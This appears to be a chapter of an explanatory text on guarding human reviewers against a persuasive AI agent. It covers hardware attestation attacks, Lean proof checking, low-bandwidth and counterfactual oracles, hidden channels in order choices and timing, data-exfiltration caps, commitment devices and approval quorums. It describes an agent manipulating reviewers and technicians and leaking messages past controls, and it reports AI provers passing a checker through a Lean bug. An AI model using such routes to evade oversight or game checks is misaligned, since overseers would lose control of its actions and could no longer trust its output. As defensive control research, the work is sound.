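Remote attestation fails if an attacker can steal the hardware's signing key. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail that steals this key from recent Intel servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

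The servers encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. The researchers matched repeated values to work out an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's system still rated it as trustworthy. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which the machine's owner has.

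An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report that a tested model is running in protected hardware when a different program is actually running without protection. The researchers also presented an attestation from Nvidia AI chips in another computer as their own. A valid report then shows only that its sender has a key from some genuine machine. Approvals signed on a separate device are unaffected, because the device's key is never in the server's memory.

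Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protection, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. Attackers don't always need physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret that attestation relies on from an older generation of AMD servers.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes checking who looks after a machine as well as what it runs. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors, using the chip's unique identifier, and the verifier accepts reports only from those processors. A key that an attacker extracts from their own machine fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to a chip the organisation has not certified. In tests on several kinds of hardware, the extra check took less than 10 milliseconds.

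This defence assumes that no attacker can physically access the organisation's machines. A persuasive agent could get around this by convincing a data-centre technician to install a small device during routine maintenance. The technicians with access to the servers are therefore part of the trusted base, along with whoever signs the list of processors.

### Is anything gained by moving trust?

Attestation moves trust from the reviewer to chip makers and the people who hold keys, but a persuasive agent may find these people much harder to manipulate. For example, if a clerk can release money after a convincing phone call, the agent has to persuade only the clerk. When the payment service requires the director's signature, persuading the clerk achieves nothing unless the clerk can win over the director or change the rule.

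A chip maker also answers a much narrower question than a reviewer does. It certifies that a particular key belongs to a particular processor, usually long before the agent starts arguing about any invoice. A reviewer has to decide whether an urgent order makes sense while the agent argues that it does.

Attestation failures can spread further than human mistakes, because a flaw in a widely used processor affects everyone who relies on its reports, while a gullible clerk endangers one company. To limit this, Birkholz and colleagues describe having a verifier trust only the keys of specific devices, or having owners vouch for their own machines. That reduces the number of machines whose keys could be misused, but it gives more power to the people who maintain the list of trusted devices.

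Cryptographic attestation doesn't help if the agent can persuade the key holder to sign anything. The company could give the approval key for large payments to a director who has no contact with the agent and doesn't discuss payments with colleagues who do. The director would see only the payee, the account number and the amount. But to decide whether a €48,000 order was worth paying for, the director would also need records that weren't written by the agent or by anyone it could persuade.

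## Can an AI's output be accepted safely without anyone judging its arguments?

The director can't tell from the agent's own account whether a €48,000 order is worthwhile, but some of the agent's other work can be checked without trusting the agent. If the agent adds up a column of invoices, a program can add it up again. The company could accept only outputs that a program can check, and ignore the agent's arguments for them. For decisions that no program can check, the company could restrict the agent to a few short answers that can't contain an argument.

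### A test that works against any prover

Redoing the agent's work is often too expensive. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, let a weak computer check claims that it couldn't work out alone. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is a simple program that follows fixed rules and may flip coins. If the statement is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability. Soundness is the matching guarantee for false statements. If $x$ is false, then for every prover $P$,

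$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } x \text{ after exchanging messages with } P] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. "Every prover" includes one with unlimited intelligence and computing power, so nobody has to estimate how persuasive the AI is. In a debate before a human judge, by contrast, the true argument has to sound better than the false one.

A check that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this is possible. Suppose an AI claims that two large tables of numbers, the $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$, multiply to give $C$. The verifier tests the claim as follows:

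1. It flips a coin for each entry of a list $r$ of $n$ zeros and ones.
2. It computes $Br$, and then $A(Br)$.
3. It computes $Cr$, and accepts if the two results are equal.

A correct product always passes. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has at least one entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero. The test passes only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including

$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij}r_j + \sum_{k \ne j} d_{ik}r_k$$

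If the verifier flips the coin for $r_j$ last, the sum on the right is already settled by then. The two possible values of $r_j$ give results that differ by $d_{ij}$, so at most one result can be zero. A false product therefore passes with probability at most one half.

For example, the true product of $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}$ is $\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$. If the AI writes 51 instead of 50, the error shows up when $r$ is $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$, but not when it is $(0,0)$ or $(1,0)$.

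Twenty independent tests accept a false product with probability at most $2^{-20}$, which is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the tests take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for multiplying the matrices by the school method. More tests also protect against an AI that keeps submitting false claims. With sixty tests per claim, the chance of accepting even one of a billion false claims is less than one in a billion.

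The AI must not know the coin flips before it commits to an answer. If it knew that $r$ would be $(1,0)$, it could put anything in the second column. The source of the random numbers is therefore part of the trusted base, as is any administrator who could reveal them.

The purchasing agent could attach evidence to some of its own work. Suppose the company needs 100 boxes of paper. One supplier has 60 boxes at €4 each, and another has plenty at €5. The agent proposes buying 60 from the first and 40 from the second, for €440. To show that no plan is cheaper, it notes that buying $a$ boxes from the first and $b$ from the second costs

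$$4a + 5b = 5(a+b) - a \ge 500 - 60 = 440$$

A program can check this line no matter how the agent found it. Larger problems of this kind have similar certificates. But this certificate doesn't show that the price list is right or that the paper is any good.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

A company may also want to know whether a program is safe to run. Attestation can show who wrote it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described a way to accept programs from complete strangers, which they called proof-carrying code. The host, meaning the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. The program's author must supply a mathematical proof that the program obeys it. The host then does three things:

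1. It derives a logical formula from the program it has received. If the formula is true, the program can't break the policy.
2. It checks that the attached proof really proves this formula.
3. If the proof is valid, it runs the program with no further safety checks.

In one example, an operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user, and lets users install code that works on their own entries. The code may read only its own user's entry, and may change the data there only if the entry's tag isn't zero. Code that changes the data without checking the tag has no valid proof, so the operating system refuses it. If an attacker tampers with the code or the proof, either the proof check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy.

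Necula and Lee tried this on small programs that filter network traffic. Checking each proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds and had to be done only once. They found producing the proofs much harder, and named this one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Their policy covered only how a program uses memory, so a filter that threw away every message would have passed.

### Millions of lines that nobody has to read

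AI has made proofs far easier to produce. Lean, which Garby and colleagues used to verify their labels, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called its kernel checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presented a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, had written the proof in 24 days. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* followed in November.

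| Work checked in Lean | Length of the human version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages, building on much earlier work | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles | 43.1 million |
| Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry | About 7,500 pages | 16 million |

The classification alone would fill about 860,000 pages at 50 lines per page. A mathematician can rely on the result without reading those pages or trusting the agents that wrote them.

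Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities during the work, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents also reviewed one another's intermediate statements. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement because it had argued for a case instead of computing it, and another agent found a counterexample. The mistake could have wasted time, but it could hardly have led to a false theorem, because Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof of the false statement.

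Lean also exposed errors that human experts had missed. Most of the problems Axiom found in the published proof of the classification were minor, but the company had to depart from that proof in 34 noteworthy places.

An AI could still try to cheat the checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

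A stricter checker called Comparator is designed for proofs whose submitter may be cheating. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used it to test AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Comparator keeps its own copy of the statement to be proved, and rejects any proof that changes the statement, redefines a term in it, or assumes the result as an extra axiom. It also runs the whole proof through the kernel again, in case the AI tampered with its copy of Lean. Accepting a proof then requires trusting the kernel, Comparator, the isolated environment it runs in, and the people who wrote the statement.

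### Does the formal statement mean what people meant?

Lean checks a proof against a specification, the precise statement of what an output must satisfy. It can't check whether the specification matches what people intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 in all. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases produced machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The same fault can appear in several variants, so these figures aren't error rates.

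One faulty problem concerns whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$. The original text gives the solutions as $x + u\sqrt3 = (2+\sqrt3)^n$, where $u = y - 2x$, but $x$ and $u$ are swapped on the left side, which should be $u + x\sqrt3$. For example, $x = 1$ and $y = 4$ solve the equation and give $u = 2$. The corrected left side is then $2 + \sqrt3$, which matches $n = 1$, while the printed one is $1 + 2\sqrt3$, or about 4.46, which is not a power of $2 + \sqrt3$. The Lean version copied the error and also left out the definition of $u$.

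That mistake is fairly safe, because an AI can't prove a false statement and somebody will eventually ask why. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because the AI can prove it. In another of the faulty problems, the conditions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

A proof can also be correct but answer a different question. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of a problem that Erdős had posed. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement before everyone got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that Erdős had asked two versions and Aristotle had proved the easier one. Only someone who knew the problem's history could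 notice the difference, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version.

These errors are common even when experts look for them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review each one. Contributors have since corrected 291 misformalizations, statements that don't express the intended mathematics. An audit of 100 statements found 14 misformalizations, including four that were impossible to prove and three that were weaker than intended. Sometimes the error was in the original question. When contributors tried to formalize another Erdős problem, they found that it needed several conditions nobody had written down.

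Specifications are usually harder to write outside mathematics. Suppose the company asks its agent for a program that removes duplicate invoices, and specifies that no invoice number may appear twice in the result. A program that deletes every invoice meets this specification. The company then adds that every number in the original list must still appear once. But two suppliers may both have sent an invoice numbered 1001, so the program may delete a genuine invoice.

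*Intent Formalization* (2026) calls this distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and proposes that AI should help people turn their wishes into specifications. Someone then has to check the AI's specification, and *AuXSpec* (2026) describes the lack of efficient, reliable ways to do this as a central obstacle. If the purchasing agent drafts the specification and explains it to a worst-case reviewer, the reviewer will approve one that permits any action the agent chooses.

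The company can reduce this risk by having people whom the agent can't reach write the specification before the task begins. Those people can also test it on cases with known answers, including bad outputs that it should reject. *Formal Conjectures* shows the value of writing the specification early. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement of the conjecture already in the collection, so nobody could adjust the statement to suit the result.

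### Which questions can a machine settle?

| Question | What a machine can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this calculation correct? | The answer, often faster than by redoing it | Whether the inputs were true |
| Can this program pay an account that isn't on the list? | A proof that it can't | Whether the list is right |
| Is this the cheapest plan at the listed prices? | A certificate, for many planning problems | Whether the cheapest plan is a good one |
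| Did the goods arrive? | A signed delivery record | Whether the signer looked in the crate |
| Is a €48,000 machine worth buying? | Whether it fits the budget | Nearly everything else |
| Is a new AI model safe to release? | Its scores on chosen tests | Whether it will behave well afterwards |

The first three questions concern numbers or programs, which a machine can examine in full. The machine can't check the delivery directly, so it has to rely on somebody's report. The last two questions also depend on what people value and on predictions that no one knows how to prove. A company can still specify particular harms, such as paying an unlisted account, even if it can't define a good decision.

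Strict checking also rejects some correct work. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. The best system solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. The problems are very hard, but they point out that an AI may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because it needs standard results that nobody has formalized yet. Some problems can't be stated with the available definitions.

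### Leaving no room for an argument

A proof file could also carry a message meant to persuade whoever opens it. Such a message would be easy to fit into thirteen million lines, so a cautious company would show its staff only the checker's one-bit verdict, pass or fail.

With $b$ bits, a system can send at most $2^b$ different messages. If the purchasing agent may only choose one of eight listed suppliers, each choice carries 3 bits, because $2^3 = 8$. The agent can't flatter the reviewer, invent a deadline or mention a colleague who has already agreed. The company can examine all eight possible answers in advance and ask what would happen if the reviewer acted on each one. If $L$ is the list of answers, the most the company can lose from a single choice is

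$$\max_{m \in L}\ \text{loss}(m)$$

which doesn't depend on how clever the agent is. An agent that sends free text offers no such list to examine.

Small messages add up, however. At 3 bits each, 250 choices carry 750 bits, or about 94 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a telephone number and a short request. An accomplice who sees the orders could decode the message, though a reviewer is unlikely to do so by accident.

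The company must also close the other channels. Payment amounts can carry hidden messages, so a program should calculate them from the price list. The timing of an order can carry them too. An agent that can order in any minute of an eight-hour day has 480 options, or about 9 bits, three times as much as the choice of supplier. Releasing every order at noon closes this channel.

### Oracles

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this idea to oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. The paper assumes that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Its "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. No one knows how to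 make that estimate reliably, so a list that people have examined item by item seems safer.

The oracle must also maximize only its reward for the current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles may each deliver half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that divide into parts, so that people can verify each part before asking for the next.

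Some questions are unsuitable because the answer changes the outcome. If people buy a share because the oracle picked it, its price may rise for that reason alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" avoids this problem and can give answers of any length. The company could ask it, for example, what price a supplier will charge in three months.

1. The oracle writes down its prediction, $o$.
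2. With a small probability, an erasure happens. Nobody ever reads the prediction, and an automatic system waits for the true price, $F$, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the prediction.

The reward is $R = I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $S$ is a scoring rule such as $-(F-o)^2$. The expected score after an erasure $E$ is

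$$-\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(o - \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]\big)^2$$

The oracle can't affect the first term, so it does best by predicting the average price it expects if nobody reads the prediction. Influencing readers doesn't increase its reward, because people read the prediction only when there is no reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on predictions people read would have predicted 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, which was accurate only when nobody saw it.

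That can be a drawback, but it suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. It also proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the world model the AI uses for planning, so the designers don't have to discard any real answers.

In the original design, the oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. With an erasure rate of 1%, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. The automatic scorer must also be impossible to manipulate and have access to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the prediction. Nobody may respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in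 which people have read the second one's answer.

I think the most serious objection is that the counterfactual design works through the oracle's motives.

This oracle design assumes that the AI wants only its reward, which nobody can yet confirm for a large model. An oracle with other aims could forgo the reward and write a long, persuasive answer. A fixed list of allowed answers still limits each answer whatever the oracle wants, but the company would then have to count the bits across all the oracle's answers.

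### Caps on outgoing data

Some companies already limit how much data can leave a system, regardless of what the data means. In May 2025, Anthropic announced such limits on the secure systems that hold its models' weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief who has to copy them slowly is more likely to be caught.

Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the company caps outbound data at 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the model out would take 100 days, even if every employee who saw the traffic believed there was a good reason for it, because the enforcement point only counts bytes. But the thief might compress the model first, so the company should base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful. The cap also works only if the agent can't persuade anyone to raise it or to carry a disk out of the building.

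A cap of ten gigabytes a day does nothing to prevent persuasion, because it leaves room for two million letters of 5,000 characters each. It also doesn't stop the theft of a 256-bit key, which takes up only 32 bytes. Volume caps protect large amounts of data. Limiting the AI to a choice from a list of eight answers leaves it no room to make an argument.

### Harm in a single bit

A short answer can still be a harmful recommendation. A wrong "yes" on whether a drug is safe or whether to release a new AI model takes only one bit and may kill many people. If one of the eight suppliers is a fraud, the AI can choose it every time with 3 bits. The harm comes from what people do with the answer, so a short list of possible answers is safe only if the company could accept the result of acting on any of them. "Yes" may not meet that condition when the question is about an irreversible step.

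Mechanical checks can remove some bad options before the agent chooses. A program could reject any supplier whose price is more than 10% above the lowest price and let the agent choose among the rest. The reviewer would then see only the chosen supplier's name and the result of the check.

The company would lose the agent's explanations, which are often the most useful part of its work. If an honest agent read that a supplier's factory had burned down, it couldn't use the list to report this. The company could add a ninth answer, "look into this supplier", which would raise each choice from 3 bits to about 3.2. The reviewer would then have to investigate using records that the agent hadn't written. A hostile agent could waste the reviewer's time with false alarms, but it couldn't tell the reviewer what to find.

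## Which commitments can reviewers make that they cannot be talked out of?

An agent restricted to short answers may still reach a reviewer in other ways, such as through a colleague who reads its full reports. Reviewers who expect to hear a persuasive case can decide beforehand what they won't do. A commitment device is an arrangement that removes an option for one's later self or makes it harder to choose.

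In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster took the standard example of binding yourself from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. For Elster, binding yourself means setting up some process in the outside world, so a private resolution to stand firm doesn't count. The economist Thomas Schelling studied everyday examples, such as putting the alarm clock across the room. He had earlier pointed out that binding yourself can also help against other people, because there is little point in pressing someone who can't give in.

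*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some future choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". In one of its examples, a runner promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of her training route. That penalty is finite, so if running comes to seem more than $1,000 worse than walking, she will walk and pay.

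A reviewer who faces a penalty is in the same position. Let $c$ be the penalty for breaking a commitment and $v$ what the reviewer believes they would lose by keeping it. The reviewer breaks it when

$$v > c$$

An agent can't change the penalty $c$, but it can change what the reviewer believes. A buyer who would lose a €1,000 bonus for approving an unlisted supplier will still approve one if the agent convinces them that the factory will otherwise close. A worst-case reviewer accepts any penalty, so penalties don't change the set of reachable outcomes $R$. If the buyer has no power to approve unlisted suppliers, the value $v$ they place on approval makes no difference.

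A commitment can shrink $R$ either by taking away one of the reviewer's powers or by cutting the reviewer off from the agent and everyone the agent can persuade.

### The bank time lock

A time lock takes away everyone's power to open a vault until a set hour, even with the right key or combination. An employee sets the clock at closing time. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* reports that time locks existed by 1831, but bankers were reluctant to use a lock that kept them out too. They changed their minds after a series of robberies in the late 1860s in which criminals kidnapped bank managers. A 1938 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes how robbers would follow the official who knew the combination, break into his home after midnight and torture him until he revealed it. A time lock made the combination useless until morning, so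 torturing the official at night would not open the vault.

The lock maker James Sargent installed a time lock at a bank in Morrison, Illinois, in May 1874. Safeguard Safes' *The origins of the S&G time lock* calls it the first on a bank vault. For a while afterward, robbers still forced bank staff to give up combinations. In January 1876, according to the New England Historical Society, robbers in Northampton, Massachusetts, got one from a cashier this way and took $1.6 million.

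OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history from the US bank regulator, describes a raid in Northfield, Minnesota, later that year. The acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, insisted he couldn't open the safe's time lock. The robbers believed him and got away with only $26.70, but they murdered him. The safe was in fact unlocked, and a cleverer gang would have found that out by trying the door. Similarly, a reviewer who merely tells an agent "my hands are tied" is protected only as long as the agent believes it.

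Even a working time lock cannot stop an employee persuaded before closing time from setting the clock for midnight, or one still persuaded in the morning from opening the vault as usual. The lock can also keep out its owners. *In the Vault*, from the Milken Center for Advancing the American Dream, describes how a Washington bank's main vault failed to open on schedule in March 1957, which put $100 million out of reach. The bank's leaders suspected that the custodian had set the weekend schedule wrongly, but he was in hospital after a heart attack. The bank had to withdraw cash from another bank to stay open.

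### Do people bind themselves, and does it work?

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a device that removes an option. A rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had picked. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28.4%) opened it. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. The difference was about $8 per person, including those who declined the offer. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that only about half of those who opened an account made any deposits after the first.

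Clients couldn't change the terms later, but the bank would release the money to someone with a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof of moving away. After six months, nobody had used these exceptions. Ashraf and colleagues also noted that a client saving towards a fixed amount could borrow the missing sum for five minutes, show it to the bank and withdraw everything. They found no sign that anyone had done this, but an agent trying to get the money would soon suggest it.

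*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, by Giné, Karlan and Zinman, tested a commitment device that makes smoking more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Smokers could deposit money for six months and lose it to charity if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. About 11% of those offered the contract signed. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* reports that the offer raised the share who passed the test by 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points, compared with a pass rate of 8.9% to 14.7% in the comparison group. That is a large improvement for such a cheap scheme, but 66% of the smokers who signed failed to quit, even though they had volunteered and had their own money at stake.

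The two experiments suggest that most people won't bind themselves when given the choice, so a company should probably impose commitments on its reviewers. Bryan and colleagues describe a study that supports this. Student workers who had to meet evenly spaced deadlines did best, followed by those who set their own deadlines and then those with only a final deadline. The two experiments don't show that removing an option works better in general, because saving and giving up nicotine are very different tasks. Neither experiment involved an opponent who argued back.

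Banks in Singapore offer a commitment device against fraud. Customers can lock part of their savings so that nobody, including a thief with their login, can transfer it online. Fintech News Singapore reports that more than 350,000 customers had locked nearly S$28 billion by the end of May 2025. But Gagua's *Why Singaporeans are okay with locking away over $4b of their money* explains that customers can still get at the money with a physical card or at a branch. A swindler who has persuaded the customer only needs to send them to the bank, so against persuasion the lock adds only some trouble and a chance that the staff notice.

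### Rules written before the case

Reviewers can write down how they will decide before they see any case. People seem to choose differently in advance. In another experiment that Bryan and colleagues describe, participants picked three films to watch on three different days. Among those who picked all three at the start, 71% chose something highbrow for the last day, compared with about 45% of those who picked on the day itself.

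Scientists restrain themselves by setting rules in advance. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, fixed the criteria for success before testing AI monitors that check payments. One attack then broke the worst-case test, so under the rule Zanolini had to report a negative result. But scientists can break such a rule if they accept the damage to their reputation, and a worst-case reviewer would break it.

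A rule binds the reviewer when the payment service enforces it. The company might bar payments to any supplier that has been on the approved list for less than 30 days. The reviewer who received the urgent €48,000 invoice could still add the unknown firm to the list, but the service would block any payment to it until the 30 days had passed.

The conditions have to be facts that the reviewer doesn't supply. "Pay sooner if the order is urgent" still leaves a person to decide whether the order is urgent. The service can read the date a supplier joined the list from its own records, as long as nobody the agent can reach can edit them.

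Rules written in advance will miss some cases, so they need a default. If the default is to ask a person, an agent will try to make its request look like a case the rules don't cover. If the default is to refuse, the company will sometimes turn down a purchase that everybody would have wanted.

### Forms that leave out the agent's words

A review form can show what an action would do without letting the agent comment on it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested forms that fixed software fills in from the action itself. In one example, the agent emails a report to the user's boss as requested, but also sends a hidden copy to an attacker. The agent's description leaves out the copy, but the form lists both recipients.

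Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. When the form showed the explanation next to the true details, 54% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5% when they removed the explanation. They tested no people, so these figures show how much the form's design could help a gullible reader but not how common such readers are.

Fifteen AI models also acted as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description alone and 98% from the form. Removing the explanation made almost no difference to the models because they read the true details either way. With the form, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious.

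Unlike an enforced rule, a restricted form does not limit the reviewer's powers. It may keep a persuasive agent from influencing the reviewer, but only if the reviewer receives nothing else from the agent, directly or through others. A reviewer who read the agent's weekly report that morning may already be convinced, and will approve a harmful action even if the form describes it truthfully. Kodathala and colleagues do not analyze cases where people knowingly approve a harmful action.

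An agent can use even a form field to send a message, such as a misleading payee name, so that name should again come from the company's own records. The agent can also send the same request repeatedly. In the simulations, flooding a modelled human approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time, even though the software limited how many the agent could make.

### When does waiting help?

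A compulsory wait gives a hurried reviewer time to think. Whether it protects a persuaded one depends partly on how long people stay persuaded.

In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. The effect faded more in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where 36% to 42% of the change in people's opinions remained a month after they had discussed British politics with GPT-4o.

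Newer studies also disagree about how quickly the effects fade. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured how willing people were to admit they might be wrong, and found no detectable fading after 14 days. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), an AI argued for one of two moral outlooks. Both effects were still present two weeks later, although one had partly faded.

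In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

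These results give little support to a short wait. If about 39% of an effect is left after 30 days and it fades at a steady rate, then the share left after a week is

$$0.39^{7/30} \approx 0.80$$

The true share may be lower, because opinions probably fade fastest at first. But if a company holds an invoice for a week, its reviewer will probably still be mostly persuaded, and no company can hold every invoice for ten months.

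All these figures also apply only if the conversation ends. If the agent can write to the reviewer every day, the wait gives it more time to argue. Nobody knows much about the effect. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that existing studies often measure opinions right after a single exposure, and presents a dataset in which people talked to an AI about the same topic over four weeks.

The company could design a more useful wait for large payments:

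1. The reviewer approves a payment, and the payment service holds it for five days.
2. The agent loses every channel to the reviewer during that time.
3. A colleague who has had no contact with the agent or the reviewer calls the supplier, using the number in the company's records, and enters the result.
4. The service pays only if the call confirmed the order and the reviewer approves again.

An ordinary reviewer might have second thoughts by the fifth day, especially after learning what the supplier said, but a worst-case reviewer will approve the payment both times. In that case, only the colleague's call can stop the payment, and waiting without it just delays the loss.

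Singapore lets the police, rather than the persuaded person, impose a wait. VietnamPlus' *Singapore enacts law allowing bank account freezes to prevent scams* reports that the police can restrict a scam victim's bank transactions for 30 days and extend this up to five times. Victims can't make the transfer even if they are certain it is genuine. Outside information also helps while a fraud is still going on. Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 300 Ongoing Scams* (2026) reports that the operation averted more than S$24 million in losses, though this is the police's own estimate of what would otherwise have been lost.

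### Do more signatures help?

Requiring several people to approve looks like a strong defence. If an agent has a 10% chance of persuading each of three reviewers, and the three chances are independent, it persuades all of them with probability

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or once in a thousand attempts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the same multiplication to justify stacking safeguards, and warns that linked failures erode the benefit.

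Reviewers' failures are linked when they all read the same argument. Suppose that 5% of the agent's arguments would convince anybody, and that the rest convince each reviewer independently with probability $q$. Each reviewer's overall risk is still 10% if $q$ is about 0.053. The chance that all $n$ reviewers approve is then

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q^n$$

| Reviewers who must all approve | Independent risks | Shared argument | Worst case |
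|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 100% |

When the same argument can sway all three reviewers, the chance that it persuades all of them is fifty times higher than multiplying their individual chances would give, and adding more reviewers hardly helps. If the agent can persuade every reviewer, adding more doesn't help at all. Reviewers can also be fooled together if they see the same false display, as Bybit's three signers did. Zanolini recommends counting independent sources of evidence instead of votes, and including a checker that can't be persuaded, such as a program that compares fields.

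A larger pool of reviewers can weaken a control. If any three out of ten people may approve a payment, the agent can try all ten. If it has an independent 10% chance of persuading each person, it gets at least three approvals 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% when three named people must all agree.

In the worst case, a quorum depends only on how many of its members the agent can reach. Suppose a payment needs $k$ approvals from a group of $n$ people, and the agent can reach $m$ of them. The agent can't force the payment through if

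$$m \le k-1$$

If $k$ of $n$ reviewers must sign, at least $n-k+1$ of them must therefore be people the system cannot persuade. That means one person when all three reviewers must sign, two when two of three must sign, and eight in the three-out-of-ten scheme.

The count $m$ includes people the agent reaches through others. Suppose the agent talks only to Ana. She may sincerely repeat its case to Ben over lunch, and Ben may repeat it to the director he reports to. All three then count as reached, although the director has never read anything the agent wrote.

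A director may also sign without checking a payment after seeing that two trusted colleagues, whom the agent persuaded, have approved it. The payment service should therefore hide the other votes until everybody has decided. A signer the agent can't reach may still be careless or mistaken. The quorum guarantees only that the agent can't get that signer's approval by arguing.

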